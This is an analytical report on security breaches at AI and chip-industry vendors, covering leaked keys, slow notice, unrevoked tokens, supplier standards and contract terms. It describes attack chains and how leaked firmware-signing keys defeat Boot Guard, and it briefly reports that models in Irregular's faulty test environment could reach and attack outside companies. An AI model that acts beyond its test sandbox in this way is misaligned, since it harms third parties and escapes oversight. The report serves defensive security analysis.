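Irregular told OpenAI about its faulty tests two days after Anthropic had reported the fault. Customers usually learn of a data theft more slowly, because the vendor has to notice the theft and then work out whose files the attacker copied. Until then, a customer has no particular reason to disconnect the vendor, warn its own users or replace the keys that the vendor holds.

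Customers may not learn of a theft for weeks. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a theft at TiDB Cloud, a database service run by PingCAP. Someone used stolen credentials to copy internal data, including customers' encrypted API keys, between 9 September and 7 October 2026. PingCAP disclosed the theft on 19 October, so the thief could have had some of the data for almost six weeks before customers knew.

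### The Mixpanel breach

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to track activity on the website where software developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 an attacker got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a dataset about the website's users.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Mixpanel detects a smishing campaign (phishing by text message) |
| 9 November | Mixpanel learns of the intruder, according to OpenAI |
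| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI a copy of the affected dataset |
| 26 November | OpenAI publishes a notice and is already contacting users |
| 19 December | OpenAI corrects its description of who was affected |

According to Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*, the company ended active sessions, replaced compromised credentials, reset every employee's password and hired outside investigators. It also reviewed its sign-in and export records, which a vendor can use to find out whose data was taken.

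OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the exposed data could include names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The attacker didn't get chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details, so OpenAI told users they didn't need to change their passwords or keys, but warned them about phishing. A thief who knows that someone has a developer account, and which organisation it belongs to, can write a much more convincing fake message from OpenAI.

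OpenAI first described the people affected as API users. In December it added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. It said it had already notified them along with the others affected.

OpenAI received the dataset 17 days after Mixpanel detected the campaign and went public a day later, so Mixpanel seems to have caused most of the delay. But Mixpanel had told OpenAI earlier that it was investigating, and neither company has said when. OpenAI could have warned every developer about fake messages at that point, though that would have alarmed many people whose data was safe. Because only contact details were at risk, the wait probably did little harm.

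OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it. It also began wider security reviews of its vendors and said it was raising its requirements for them. This was a strict response to a fairly minor loss, especially since OpenAI kept working with Mercor after a breach there a few months later. The difference is presumably partly because a company can replace an analytics tool easily, or go a month without one before users notice, whereas thousands of experts are hard to find elsewhere.

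### Deciding whether and when to give notice

A vendor may also find an attack quickly and misjudge it. On 11 March 2026 the chip-testing company Trio-Tech International discovered that ransomware had encrypted files at its subsidiary in Singapore. Management decided the attack was not material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor wouldn't consider it important. A week later the attackers published some of the stolen data, SecurityWeek reported, and management changed its mind.

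Trio-Tech International's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is dated 20 March, nine days after the company discovered the attack. It was still on time, because US rules give a listed company four business days to report an attack after deciding that it is material. In its revised assessment, Trio-Tech wrote only that the attack "may constitute a material cybersecurity event", and that it expected no material effect on that quarter's results. It still didn't know how much data the attackers had.

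Trio-Tech had good reason to suspect theft from the start, because ransomware groups have for years routinely copied files before encrypting them. Its original judgement would have been reasonable if locked files had been the only problem. Materiality to the supplier is also the wrong test for a customer, because a chip company's test results could be worth a lot to its rivals even if their theft made almost no difference to the testing firm's revenue.

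Some suppliers disclose attacks sooner. Greig reported in *Leading Japanese semiconductor supplier responding to ransomware attack* that Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, disclosed an attack in February 2026 while it had only preliminary findings. Early notice lets customers start checking the supplier's emails and connections more carefully before they know what they have lost.

Early notice is most useful when the vendor holds customers' keys. Braintrust, which helps companies test and monitor their AI systems, stores the keys its customers use to access AI providers. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, Braintrust discovered on 4 May 2026 that hackers had got into one of its Amazon cloud accounts, and it emailed customers about the breach the next day. Customers could replace their keys without waiting to learn whether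 the hackers had taken them, because replacing a key that wasn't stolen takes little work.

In the Fireworks breach, the intruder read Uber's driving-licence data a day after Fireworks had noticed the misuse of its credentials, and Fireworks contacted Uber two days later. If Fireworks had warned Uber on the day it noticed the misuse, the theft might have been prevented. But Fireworks may not have known that day that the intruder could reach Uber's storage.

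### How quickly customers cut off their vendors

| Customer and vendor | Speed | What the customer ended | What it could not recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC and Kinmax | Immediately, according to TSMC | All exchange of data | Copied server setup files |
| OpenAI and Mixpanel | Within 18 days of detection | All use of the vendor | Names, email addresses and account IDs |
| Meta and Mercor | Within days of the breach becoming public | All projects, at first as a pause | Any training data or methods that the attackers copied |
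| Uber and Fireworks | The day Fireworks contacted it | Its connections to Fireworks | Licence data that the intruder had read two days earlier |

None of these customers seems to have been slow to act once it knew enough. Uber acted about as fast as it could have and still lost the data. Cutting off a vendor prevents further losses, but the thief keeps the copies already made. The vendor usually keeps copies too, including backups. A customer that has just ended the contract has less influence over when the vendor deletes them, so this is one reason to begin with a pause.

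For a complete cut-off, the customer also has to disable every key it has issued to the vendor, and large companies often don't have a full list of these keys. Cursor lost its coding agents' records through a key it had given to Fireworks. David recommends practising a cut-off before it's needed. An AI developer would also learn from the exercise which vendors it can't disconnect without taking its own service offline, likely including its main cloud provider.

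### Stolen cloud keys that still work

A cloud provider checks a key each time someone uses it, so deleting the key from the provider's records disables every copy almost at once. Creating or disabling a key takes minutes. Amazon lets a user have two access keys at the same time, so the owner can put a new key into each program that needs it before disabling the old one.

Finding the programs that use the old key takes much longer. If the owner misses one, it fails when the old key stops working. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports that 64% of the working keys it found in public code in 2022 still worked four years later. The company says this is because teams fear causing an outage. Many keys in public code presumably belong to hobby projects or forgotten experiments, so the figure may be lower for large companies that know their keys were stolen.

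But large companies also leave stolen keys active. TechRadar reported on 21 August 2026, almost five months after the LiteLLM compromise, that the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont had tested some of the stolen keys and found that they still worked. The organisation they belonged to insisted that it had replaced them. It may have believed this, because someone can create a new key and forget to disable the old one, which then still works. No one has published how many keys were still valid.

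In July, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warned victims to treat the stolen credentials as a lasting risk because criminals connected to the group would probably use them long after the theft.

Cutting off all access before issuing new keys stops work in the meantime, but it prevents an attacker from using an old key to read the new ones. Aqua Security missed some of Trivy's credentials in March, and it also replaced credentials over a few days instead of all at once, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*. During that time, an attacker with one valid token could have read the new credentials as they appeared.

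CloudSEK, quoted in Cyber Daily, summarised the result as "one un-revoked token, three tools deep". Aqua Security had contained the attack of 19 March, but its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) records that on 22 March the attacker published two more infected versions of Trivy and made some of the company's internal code public.

LiteLLM, which had suffered from Aqua's mistake, then made a similar one. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, sets out what happened:

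1. On 27 May 2026 someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. It contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents.
2. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation. Nobody revoked the master key.
3. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool, and found a token that gave full control of all LiteLLM's code on GitHub.
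4. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0.

The company had 136 days to revoke a key it knew was exposed. It responded much faster in October. Staff noticed the malicious version after about 80 minutes and got it blocked on PyPI shortly afterwards. Removing the ready-made images took almost another hour, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them.

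That was still too slow for some users. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could run. A user who read the warning the next morning and immediately replaced every key could already have had their keys misused, though no organisation has publicly confirmed a breach through this release.

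This time LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking every token it had, including those it didn't think the attacker could have reached. That is disruptive, but replacing only some credentials has failed before. Heaton describes the same failure at Zeabur, a small company that hosts applications. After a breach in August 2026, Zeabur changed its credentials but missed administrator tokens that never expired and hadn't been changed since January 2024. In October an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million stored settings, where customers often keep passwords and keys, from 321,810 accounts.

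An intruder can also use a stolen key to create new ones, which keep working after the owner revokes the original. 杨 reports that Fireworks revoked affected credentials in bulk and blocked the attacker from creating more.

### Keys that MSI could not change

Some keys are much harder to replace. In March 2023 an extortion group called Money Message attacked MSI, the Taiwanese board partner and laptop maker. The group claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of data and demanded $4 million. TechRadar reported that MSI refused to pay, saying the theft was no real threat to its business, and that the group published the files. The files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which is supposed to stop a computer from starting with altered firmware.

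Boot Guard relies on pairs of keys. The manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key, which it keeps secret, and the computer checks the signature with the matching public key. To prevent an attacker from substituting another pair, the manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses in the chipset. (A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the key.) Whenever the computer starts, it goes through a chain of checks:

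1. Code signed by Intel reads a file called the key manifest. It checks that the manufacturer signed the file with the key whose hash is in the fuses.
2. The key manifest contains the hash of another key, and the computer uses that key to check a file called the boot policy manifest.
3. The boot policy manifest contains the hash of the first block of firmware. If the block matches, the computer runs it.

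Someone with the leaked private keys can alter the firmware, calculate its new hash and sign new manifests, and every check will pass. MSI can generate new keys, but it can't put their hash into the fuses of machines it has already sold. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) gives this as the reason current devices remain vulnerable to leaks from years ago. The fuses are made permanent so that an attacker can't change them.

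Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counts Boot Guard keys for 166 products and firmware-update signing keys for another 57. Intel and early news reports, such as Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years*, put the Boot Guard figure at 116. Binarly's figure is probably better, since its researchers published it two months later, after more analysis.

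The practical danger is smaller than these numbers suggest. Binarly examined the firmware on MSI's website and found no malicious code. An attacker also needs a way to write to the firmware chip, which usually takes administrator rights or physical access. The leak still matters because it removes the protection meant to stop an attacker who already has that access, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

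The keys also affect devices from companies other than MSI, including Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, a large builder of AI servers, according to Binarly. Intel replied that the system manufacturer generates the Boot Guard keys, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked on dark web following MSI cyber heist*. But Binarly had found Intel and Supermicro devices using the same key, which had leaked from a Lenovo manufacturer in 2022, and suspected that Intel was generating keys for its customers. Firmware from a common supplier could also explain the match. Either way, a leak at one company can expose server owners who have never dealt with it.

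A leaked key is easier to replace if it is stored in memory that an update can rewrite. Secure Boot, which checks the software that runs after the firmware, stores its main key this way. Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images and found test keys, some labelled "DO NOT TRUST", in 10% of them. The private half of one was on GitHub for about six months in 2023. Binarly publicised the problem in 2024, and by October 2025 it was finding almost no new firmware with these keys. An update is available for existing machines, but those whose owners never install it will keep trusting the test keys.

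### Which stolen things an owner can revoke

The table ranks stolen items from easiest to hardest to revoke. The last three can't be revoked, so they are ranked by how long they are likely to stay useful to a thief.

| Stolen thing | What the owner can do | What the thief keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access keys | Disable them in minutes, after finding where programs use them | Anything copied or set up beforehand |
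| Signing certificates | Revoke them and sign the software again, over days or months | The ability to fool computers that don't check for revocation |
| Hardware-anchored keys | Use new keys in new machines | The ability to sign firmware for machines already sold |
| Training methods | Develop better ones | Knowledge that loses value as models change |
| Model weights | Release a better model | A working model, for as long as the thief has hardware to run it |
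| Personal data | Warn people and pay for credit monitoring | Birth dates, faces and voices that people can't change |

Stolen signing certificates are harder to cut off than access keys because millions of computers check them separately. The two Nvidia certificates that Lapsus$ leaked in 2022 had already expired, yet Windows would still load drivers signed with them.

The order of the last two rows is debatable. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones come out, but it keeps any ability it has to find software flaws. Anyone more worried about misuse than competition could reasonably put weights at the bottom.

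Access keys, at the top of the table, are easy to revoke, but they were behind most of the harm at Fireworks, Cursor and LiteLLM because one key often opens a store of others. Fast notice helps the owners of keys most. Even immediate notice cannot undo the theft of weights or training methods, and the customer's real choice was whether to let the vendor hold them.

### Limits of the public record

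Much of what is known about these breaches comes from the thieves, who want to frighten their victims, and from the companies, which want to keep their customers calm. Nitrogen appears to habitually exaggerate its thefts, and some claims are invented. In June 2026 someone claimed to be selling a large set of Notion's data. Pyykonen (2026) wrote in *Security update (July '26)* that Notion had investigated with an outside partner and found the material was fabricated. Notion has an interest in that conclusion, but its denial is more believable because it confirmed the real theft through Fireworks a few months later.

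News reports can also overstate what researchers counted. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes 434,000 build pipelines as only potentially exposed, but TechRadar called them compromised.

Companies more often leave things out than lie. Mixpanel's public post covers the text messages and the company's response but doesn't mention that the attacker exported customers' data, a detail that comes from OpenAI. Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets, then confirmed such access a month later. Both statements may have been honest, because a company that has just started investigating won't have much evidence of anything. An early report of "no evidence" therefore means little until the investigation is over.

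The law also affects which breaches become public. Many countries and every US state require companies to tell people about certain thefts of personal data, and listed companies have to tell investors about material attacks. A privately held data vendor that loses an AI developer's grading rules may have to tell only that developer, under a confidential contract. The known cases therefore probably understate how often training methods are stolen compared with personal data such as passports and driving licences.

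A company may not notice that spies have stolen from it, and the spies have no reason to announce the theft. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had been inside the network of the chipmaker NXP for more than two years, from late 2017 to early 2020. The intrusion came to light through an investigation into an attack on an airline. The hackers breached NXP itself rather than one of its suppliers, but a supplier with less money for security would be no more likely to notice such intruders.

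The public learned the details of that intrusion more than three years after it ended. Most of the AI cases are less than a year old, so if a state took weights or training methods from a vendor in 2026, the theft could easily still be secret. The chip cases have had longer to surface, while AI developers now get far more attention from journalists and security researchers. These differences distort the comparison in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so we can't tell from the number of known cases which sector loses more through its vendors.

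## Security requirements for suppliers and how far they carry over

When a customer signs a contract with a supplier, issues it a login or connects one of its machines to the network, the customer makes many of the choices that determine how much damage a later breach will do. Chip companies have done most of their joint security work on machines, since an infected one stopped TSMC's factories in 2018.

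### Standards for factory equipment

In early 2022 SEMI, the trade association for companies that supply chip factories, published two security standards. E187 sets minimum security requirements for chipmaking machines. TSMC and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) led its task force, and TSMC says the work took more than three years. Intel and the software company Cimetrix led the work on E188, which covers whatever a supplier brings into the factory, including the devices its engineers use for repairs and updates (Amano, *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards*).

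E187 has four parts, which SEMI (2022) lists:

- Operating system: a supplier may not ship a machine whose operating system has lost its maker's support, as Wu, in *Highlights from Cybersecurity Standards Webinar*, explains.
- Network: the machine must support secure ways of sending data.
- Endpoint protection: the supplier must deal with known flaws, scan for malware and control who can use the machine.
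- Monitoring: the machine must keep logs.

E188 would probably have prevented the 2018 outbreak if the supplier had followed it, because it requires a malware scan before shipment and WannaCry was well known by then. E187's requirement for a supported operating system would not have helped, because Microsoft still supported Windows 7 in August 2018. The worm also spread among tools that TSMC already owned, and a standard for new equipment does not protect those until the factory replaces them.

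Old machines will remain a problem. SEMI's *Quick Start Guide to New Cybersecurity Standard E187* (2022) notes that equipment contracts often outlast the operating system, so a machine can meet the standard on delivery but have an unsupported operating system halfway through its working life. The guide recommends an operating system no more than two years old and continuous monitoring afterwards. It also tells buyers to repeat the supplier's scans themselves, the step TSMC's staff skipped.

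E187 and E188 would have done little about the attacks on Kinmax, Foxconn or MKS. The standards cover equipment that enters a factory, but those attackers copied files from a supplier's own computers or stopped it from delivering.

### How far the chip industry has adopted them

SEMI's standards bind suppliers mostly through customers' contracts. TSMC wrote E187 into its purchasing contracts in 2023 and set up a process to check suppliers' compliance before it brings in new equipment. Cho writes in *Expanding on Taiwan's SEMI E187 Development* that TSMC began requiring a completed checklist that September for equipment that can connect to the internet. Two Taiwanese equipment makers, Gallant Precision Machining and Contrel Technology, were the first suppliers to pass a check by an outside body.

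Formal certification took much longer. Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, announced a programme in December 2025 in *Taiwan Advances Democratic Supply Chain Cybersecurity*, and the rules followed in March 2026. An accredited laboratory tests the machine, and a separate certification body reviews the report and decides whether to certify it. In August 2026, eight years after the infection, TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Sets New Cybersecurity Standards for Chip Suppliers* reported that the first laboratory had qualified to do the testing.

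The rules are fairly light in places. A certificate lasts three years, and MODA's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026) requires the certification body to do a follow-up check at least once every three years, so a machine might get only one while its certificate is valid. People who assess test reports need a degree, a little over a year of security experience and six hours of courses.

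Other governments may also press suppliers to meet security standards. Electronic Design's *How to Secure a Semiconductor Fab*, an article by a security vendor, reports that Japan's industry ministry has issued factory guidelines in line with both standards and has indicated that they may become a condition of investment support. Taiwan's digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, told TaiwanPlus that "we require" manufacturers across the supply chain to meet certain standards, but he didn't make clear whether the requirement comes from the law or from customers' contracts.

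### TSMC's assessments and the evidence of effect

TSMC also examines how suppliers protect their own computers, which is closer to what went wrong at Kinmax. It designed an assessment with 135 items in 12 categories. It later reduced its main demands to ten control measures, which it explained to more than 800 people from 486 suppliers at a workshop in June 2024. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* says that critical suppliers must comply with the ten measures and that more than 90% of key suppliers scored an A or better in outside assessments.

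These figures show that TSMC has persuaded many suppliers to take part, but not that those suppliers suffer fewer breaches. Outside ratings usually depend heavily on what a scanner can detect from the internet. Such a rating might well miss setup files on an internal test system, like those Kinmax lost. TSMC seems to have had the 135-item assessment before the Kinmax breach, though nobody has said whether Kinmax had gone through it.

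James Tu, TSMC's head of corporate information security, makes the most direct claim that the ratings had an effect. He said in I-Connect007's *SEMI Taiwan Launches Rating Service to Strengthen Cybersecurity Across Taiwan Chip Ecosystem* that they had exposed many vulnerabilities, which suppliers then repaired. That is plausible, but Tu gave no numbers, and he chairs the SEMI committee behind the rating service.

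A fair test would compare infections or thefts at suppliers that met the requirements with those at similar suppliers that didn't. No such comparison seems to be public. TSMC isn't known to have had another outbreak like the one in 2018, but it installed automatic blocks and stronger firewalls after that attack, and these could explain the improvement even if E187 had no effect.

### NIST's draft profile for chipmakers

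The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader advice that covers a supplier's whole relationship with its customer. *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (Lynn, Baks and colleagues, 2025) explains what each of NIST's general security goals means in a chip factory, at an equipment maker and in a chip company's offices. Most of its lead authors work in the industry, at companies including ASML, Applied Materials, Intel and Tokyo Electron.

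Several of its recommendations match failures that chip companies have had:

- Keep a list of direct and indirect suppliers, ranked by how much depends on each.
- Write contracts that let the customer review a supplier's security programme.
- Make contingency plans for any part that only one company sells. Applied Materials had an obvious use for such a plan when MKS stopped shipping.
- Put response times for incidents into the contract, and check emergency contacts at least once a year.
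- Ask equipment makers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a program, so that the customer can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects it.

The advice is sensible, but *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes the profile as voluntary and still under development, according to NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project. Public comment on the draft by Lynn and colleagues closed in July 2025. The draft acknowledges that it probably marks too many goals as critical, which is a weakness in a document meant to help companies decide what to do first.

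### OpenAI's terms for its suppliers

OpenAI publishes the security terms it attaches to supplier contracts. These terms, *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), cover far more than E187 does, from staff background checks to the disposal of old disks. The table sets the main clauses beside failures from 2025 and 2026. Most of those failures affected customers other than OpenAI, so the comparison tests the wording of the terms, not OpenAI's own suppliers.

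| Subject | What the supplier must do | Failure it bears on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access reviews | Approve each request for access to systems that store OpenAI's data, and audit access rights at least every quarter | The contractor's login that opened Claude Mythos Preview | A permission that is too broad can last three months |
| Credentials | Use single sign-on with multifactor authentication, and disable a departing worker's credentials within one business day | Scale AI's documents that anyone with the link could open | The terms set no deadline for revoking a leaked key |
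| Incident notice | Send written notice within 48 hours of learning of an actual or suspected incident | The theft of Uber's licence data through Fireworks | A thief may need only one day |
| Separation | Keep OpenAI's data on production systems only, apart from other customers' data | The intrusion into Fireworks' development machines | Staff may copy data to a test machine anyway |
| Subcontractors | Sign terms at least as strict with every third party | The LiteLLM package that let attackers into Mercor | Free software usually comes with no such contract |
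| Retention | Delete or return data when the contract ends, at OpenAI's choice | The drawings from 2020 to 2023 among Foxconn's files | Data can pile up for years while the contract runs |
| Known flaws | Fix serious flaws affecting OpenAI's data within 60 days, or explain what other protection is in place | Break-ins through unpatched software | Attackers often need much less than 60 days |

The 48-hour deadline is strict by ordinary standards, and it applies even when the supplier only suspects an incident. It would still have been too slow for Uber, because an intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks noticed that its own credentials were being misused. The clause applies only once the supplier suspects that OpenAI's data is involved, and it may take days to reach that point.

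The terms require suppliers to scan the third-party code in their software for known flaws before release, but they don't require suppliers to run the scanner on a machine that holds no valuable credentials, the precaution that LiteLLM lacked.

If a supplier causes a breach by violating the terms, it must repay the costs of legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, up to the contract's liability limit. These costs arise when someone steals personal data. The clause would cover very little if the thief took grading rules or a list of a model's weak points, though that could be the greater loss to OpenAI.

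The definition of an incident also leaves out what happened at Irregular. A supplier has to report unauthorised access to OpenAI's data, or damage to it, whereas Irregular's faulty environment let models attack other companies. One clause requires suppliers to block network traffic they haven't approved in advance, and applying it strictly might have closed the open connection. But a contract with a tester should state plainly that the test environment must have no route to the internet unless both sides agree to one in writing.

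To check that a supplier meets these requirements, OpenAI has the right to inspect its records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. It can also ask for logs, audit reports and summaries of yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI uses these rights or which suppliers have negotiated weaker terms. The published version of the requirements dates from June 2025, five months before the Mixpanel breach. After the breach, OpenAI said it was raising its requirements.

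Microsoft requires suppliers that handle personal or confidential data to confirm every year that they meet its data protection requirements, and asks some of them for an independent assessment. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered partners' systems. Once a model needed the stricter of the security levels then in use, Anthropic had to document how the model would get the same protection on those systems. That rule is mainly about stolen weights, so it would not obviously have applied to a contractor who used Mythos Preview through an ordinary connection.

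### What the law adds

Legal duties mostly fall on the developer and concern its models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Meta has not. Signatories agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores a model's weights, to encrypt the weights, and to screen employees and contractors who could access them. Because these duties concern the weights, they matter for copies at a cloud provider but much less for a data vendor's rubrics or an analytics company's contact lists.

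California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against theft and tampering by insiders and outsiders. It lets developers decide what terms to set for vendors. Developers must report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury, so under that rule the authorities might never learn of a theft from a cloud provider in which no one is hurt. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

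The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management in AI was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. Contracts therefore matter more than statutes for most vendors. This could change if the European Commission decides that a developer is responsible for its testers' environments, which is one of the questions behind its inquiry into Anthropic.

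### Could AI developers agree on one standard?

The Minimum Viable Secure Product may be the nearest thing to a shared standard. It is a short security checklist that Google wrote with Salesforce, Okta and Slack for suppliers of business software and outsourced work. It would suit a company like Mixpanel quite well, but it was not designed for companies that hold model weights or run hacking tests.

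Specialists still consider security standards for AI companies unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and elsewhere to rank what the field should do next. The participants ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for the most demanding security tests second in cost-effectiveness, and incident response plans adapted to AI supply chains third.

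Three of the paper's authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells such tests and audits. The paper acknowledges that the company could profit from its recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Irregular's financial interest is a reason to be careful about the rankings, but it gives little reason to doubt that the standards are missing, since Irregular's own error showed what can happen without them.

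Chip factories were a good place to start with a single specification because several large buyers wanted similar machines, kept them for many years and already met in a trade association. A certificate is useful there because the machine changes little. SEMICON Taiwan's *From Compliance to Trust*, the summary of a 2026 conference talk, mentions that certificates apply only to particular models, versions and configurations, and that manufacturers need a process for managing changes.

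An online service may change several times a day, so a certificate for one version would be out of date within hours. A single checklist was hard to write even for factory equipment. Cho, who helped lead the work on E187, admits that the first version was too general for machines of very different complexity and defined risks inconsistently. A second version was in preparation by June 2024.

AI developers' vendors also vary much more than equipment makers do. Some, like Irregular, are small startups. OpenAI's terms ask for round-the-clock video surveillance wherever someone may store or access its data, which is reasonable for a data centre but makes no sense for a lawyer who grades answers at home. A small vendor that can't meet this requirement may sign anyway and hope that nobody checks.

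AI developers probably have little power to set security requirements for their cloud providers. Anthropic rents computers from Google, which sells a competing model, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, which is far larger and also develops models. Neither provider is likely to let a customer change its security rules or inspect its data centres freely. Large cloud companies normally give all their customers the same audit reports, and a developer that finds the reports inadequate can't easily move work that runs on thousands of GPUs to another provider.

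The contrast with chips is easy to exaggerate, though. TSMC can't replace ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, any more easily than Anthropic can replace a cloud provider. ASML's staff still helped write the NIST draft. Suppliers have their own reasons to want a common standard, because one list of requirements is cheaper to meet than a different list from every customer.

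AI developers probably also have more power than they use, at least over data vendors. Mercor, for example, gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from companies that build AI models, and it could hardly refuse if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked for the same protections. One customer has less influence, and Mercor's revenue kept growing after Meta stopped its projects. But leaving is a poor test of influence, since a vendor would much rather agree to new terms than lose the work.

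Anthropic's treatment of its outside testers is better evidence. During its pause after the incidents at Irregular, it changed the testers' terms in under six weeks, while the first version of E187 took more than three years. Anthropic could do this because the testers needed its business and it was willing to pause.

Common security terms for particular kinds of AI vendor look feasible, but a copy of E187 covering every vendor looks like a bad idea. Some requirements change slowly even when the software changes fast, such as how soon a vendor reports an incident, whether a test environment can reach the internet, and how long the vendor keeps passport scans. Developers could agree on those through an open standards body, which would also make it easier to stay within competition law. They have less bargaining power with cloud providers, so there they may gain more from encrypting memory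 and limiting outgoing data than from negotiating contract clauses.

### A worked assessment of two vendors

Suppose a developer uses two invented vendors, Fernhill and Tarn. Fernhill is a data vendor that supplies 200 property lawyers to write 5,000 questions about leases and another 10 lawyers to grade the answers. Tarn is an inference provider that runs a small model for customer support when the developer's own machines are busy. The developer works out what each vendor's job requires and removes the rest.

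| | Fernhill (data vendor) | Tarn (inference provider) |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Instructions, a place to write, and a model to try the questions on | The small model's weights, and customers' questions in readable form |
| The least it can get | Accounts on the developer's own platform, where each writer sees 25 questions and only graders see the rubric's point values | That one model, and questions without names or account numbers |
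| Limits on keys | One named account per person with multifactor authentication, access to a single model, and expiry after 14 days unless the developer renews it | A key that downloads one file, works only from approved machines and expires after an hour |
| How long it keeps data | No questions, rubrics or screenshots; identity documents only until Fernhill has checked them; pay records as long as tax law requires | No questions or answers, even in error logs; weights until one day after the contract ends |
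| Harm that remains | A grader photographs the rubric, a writer submits wrong answers, or a thief takes the pay records | An intruder reads questions as they arrive or copies the model, or Tarn goes offline |

At Fernhill, the access limits protect the questions much better than they protect the rubric. Someone who steals one writer's login gets 25 of the 5,000 questions, or 0.5%, while someone who steals one grader's login gets all the point values. A rival could learn more about the model's weaknesses from those values than from the questions. The developer could show each grader only part of the rubric, but then no grader could judge a whole answer, and the scores would probably become less consistent.

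The 14-day expiry shortens the time a forgotten account stays open, which could be about three months under quarterly reviews. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse by someone who is still on the project, so restricting access to a single model matters more.

The developer can catch wrong answers by mixing in questions that its own experts have already answered. If these make up 2% of the 5,000 questions, there will be 100 checks, which should expose a careless writer fairly soon. A dishonest writer who recognises the checks could still avoid detection, so a second lawyer should review a random sample of the other answers.

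Suppose Tarn receives 50,000 questions a day and an intruder goes unnoticed for ten days. If Tarn stores questions for 30 days, the intruder finds 1.5 million already there and collects another 500,000 as they arrive, for a total of 2 million. If Tarn stores nothing, the intruder gets only the 500,000. Zero retention prevents three-quarters of the loss in this example, and the remaining loss depends on how quickly someone notices the intruder. The developer should also plant canary tokens in some of its own test questions, because providers have kept text that customers had marked for no retention.

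A key to the weights that expires after an hour lasts long enough to download the model, but a thief who later finds it in an old log can't use it. The weights stay on Tarn's machines after the key expires, though, and an intruder there can copy them without it. Encrypting memory would make copying them harder, and capping outgoing data would slow it down.

If Tarn goes offline, the developer can send the questions to its own machines and let customers wait longer, or pay a second provider to stand by. It has no similar remedy if a model is stolen, so it should give Tarn only a model it could tolerate having published, and run anything more valuable or dangerous somewhere better protected.
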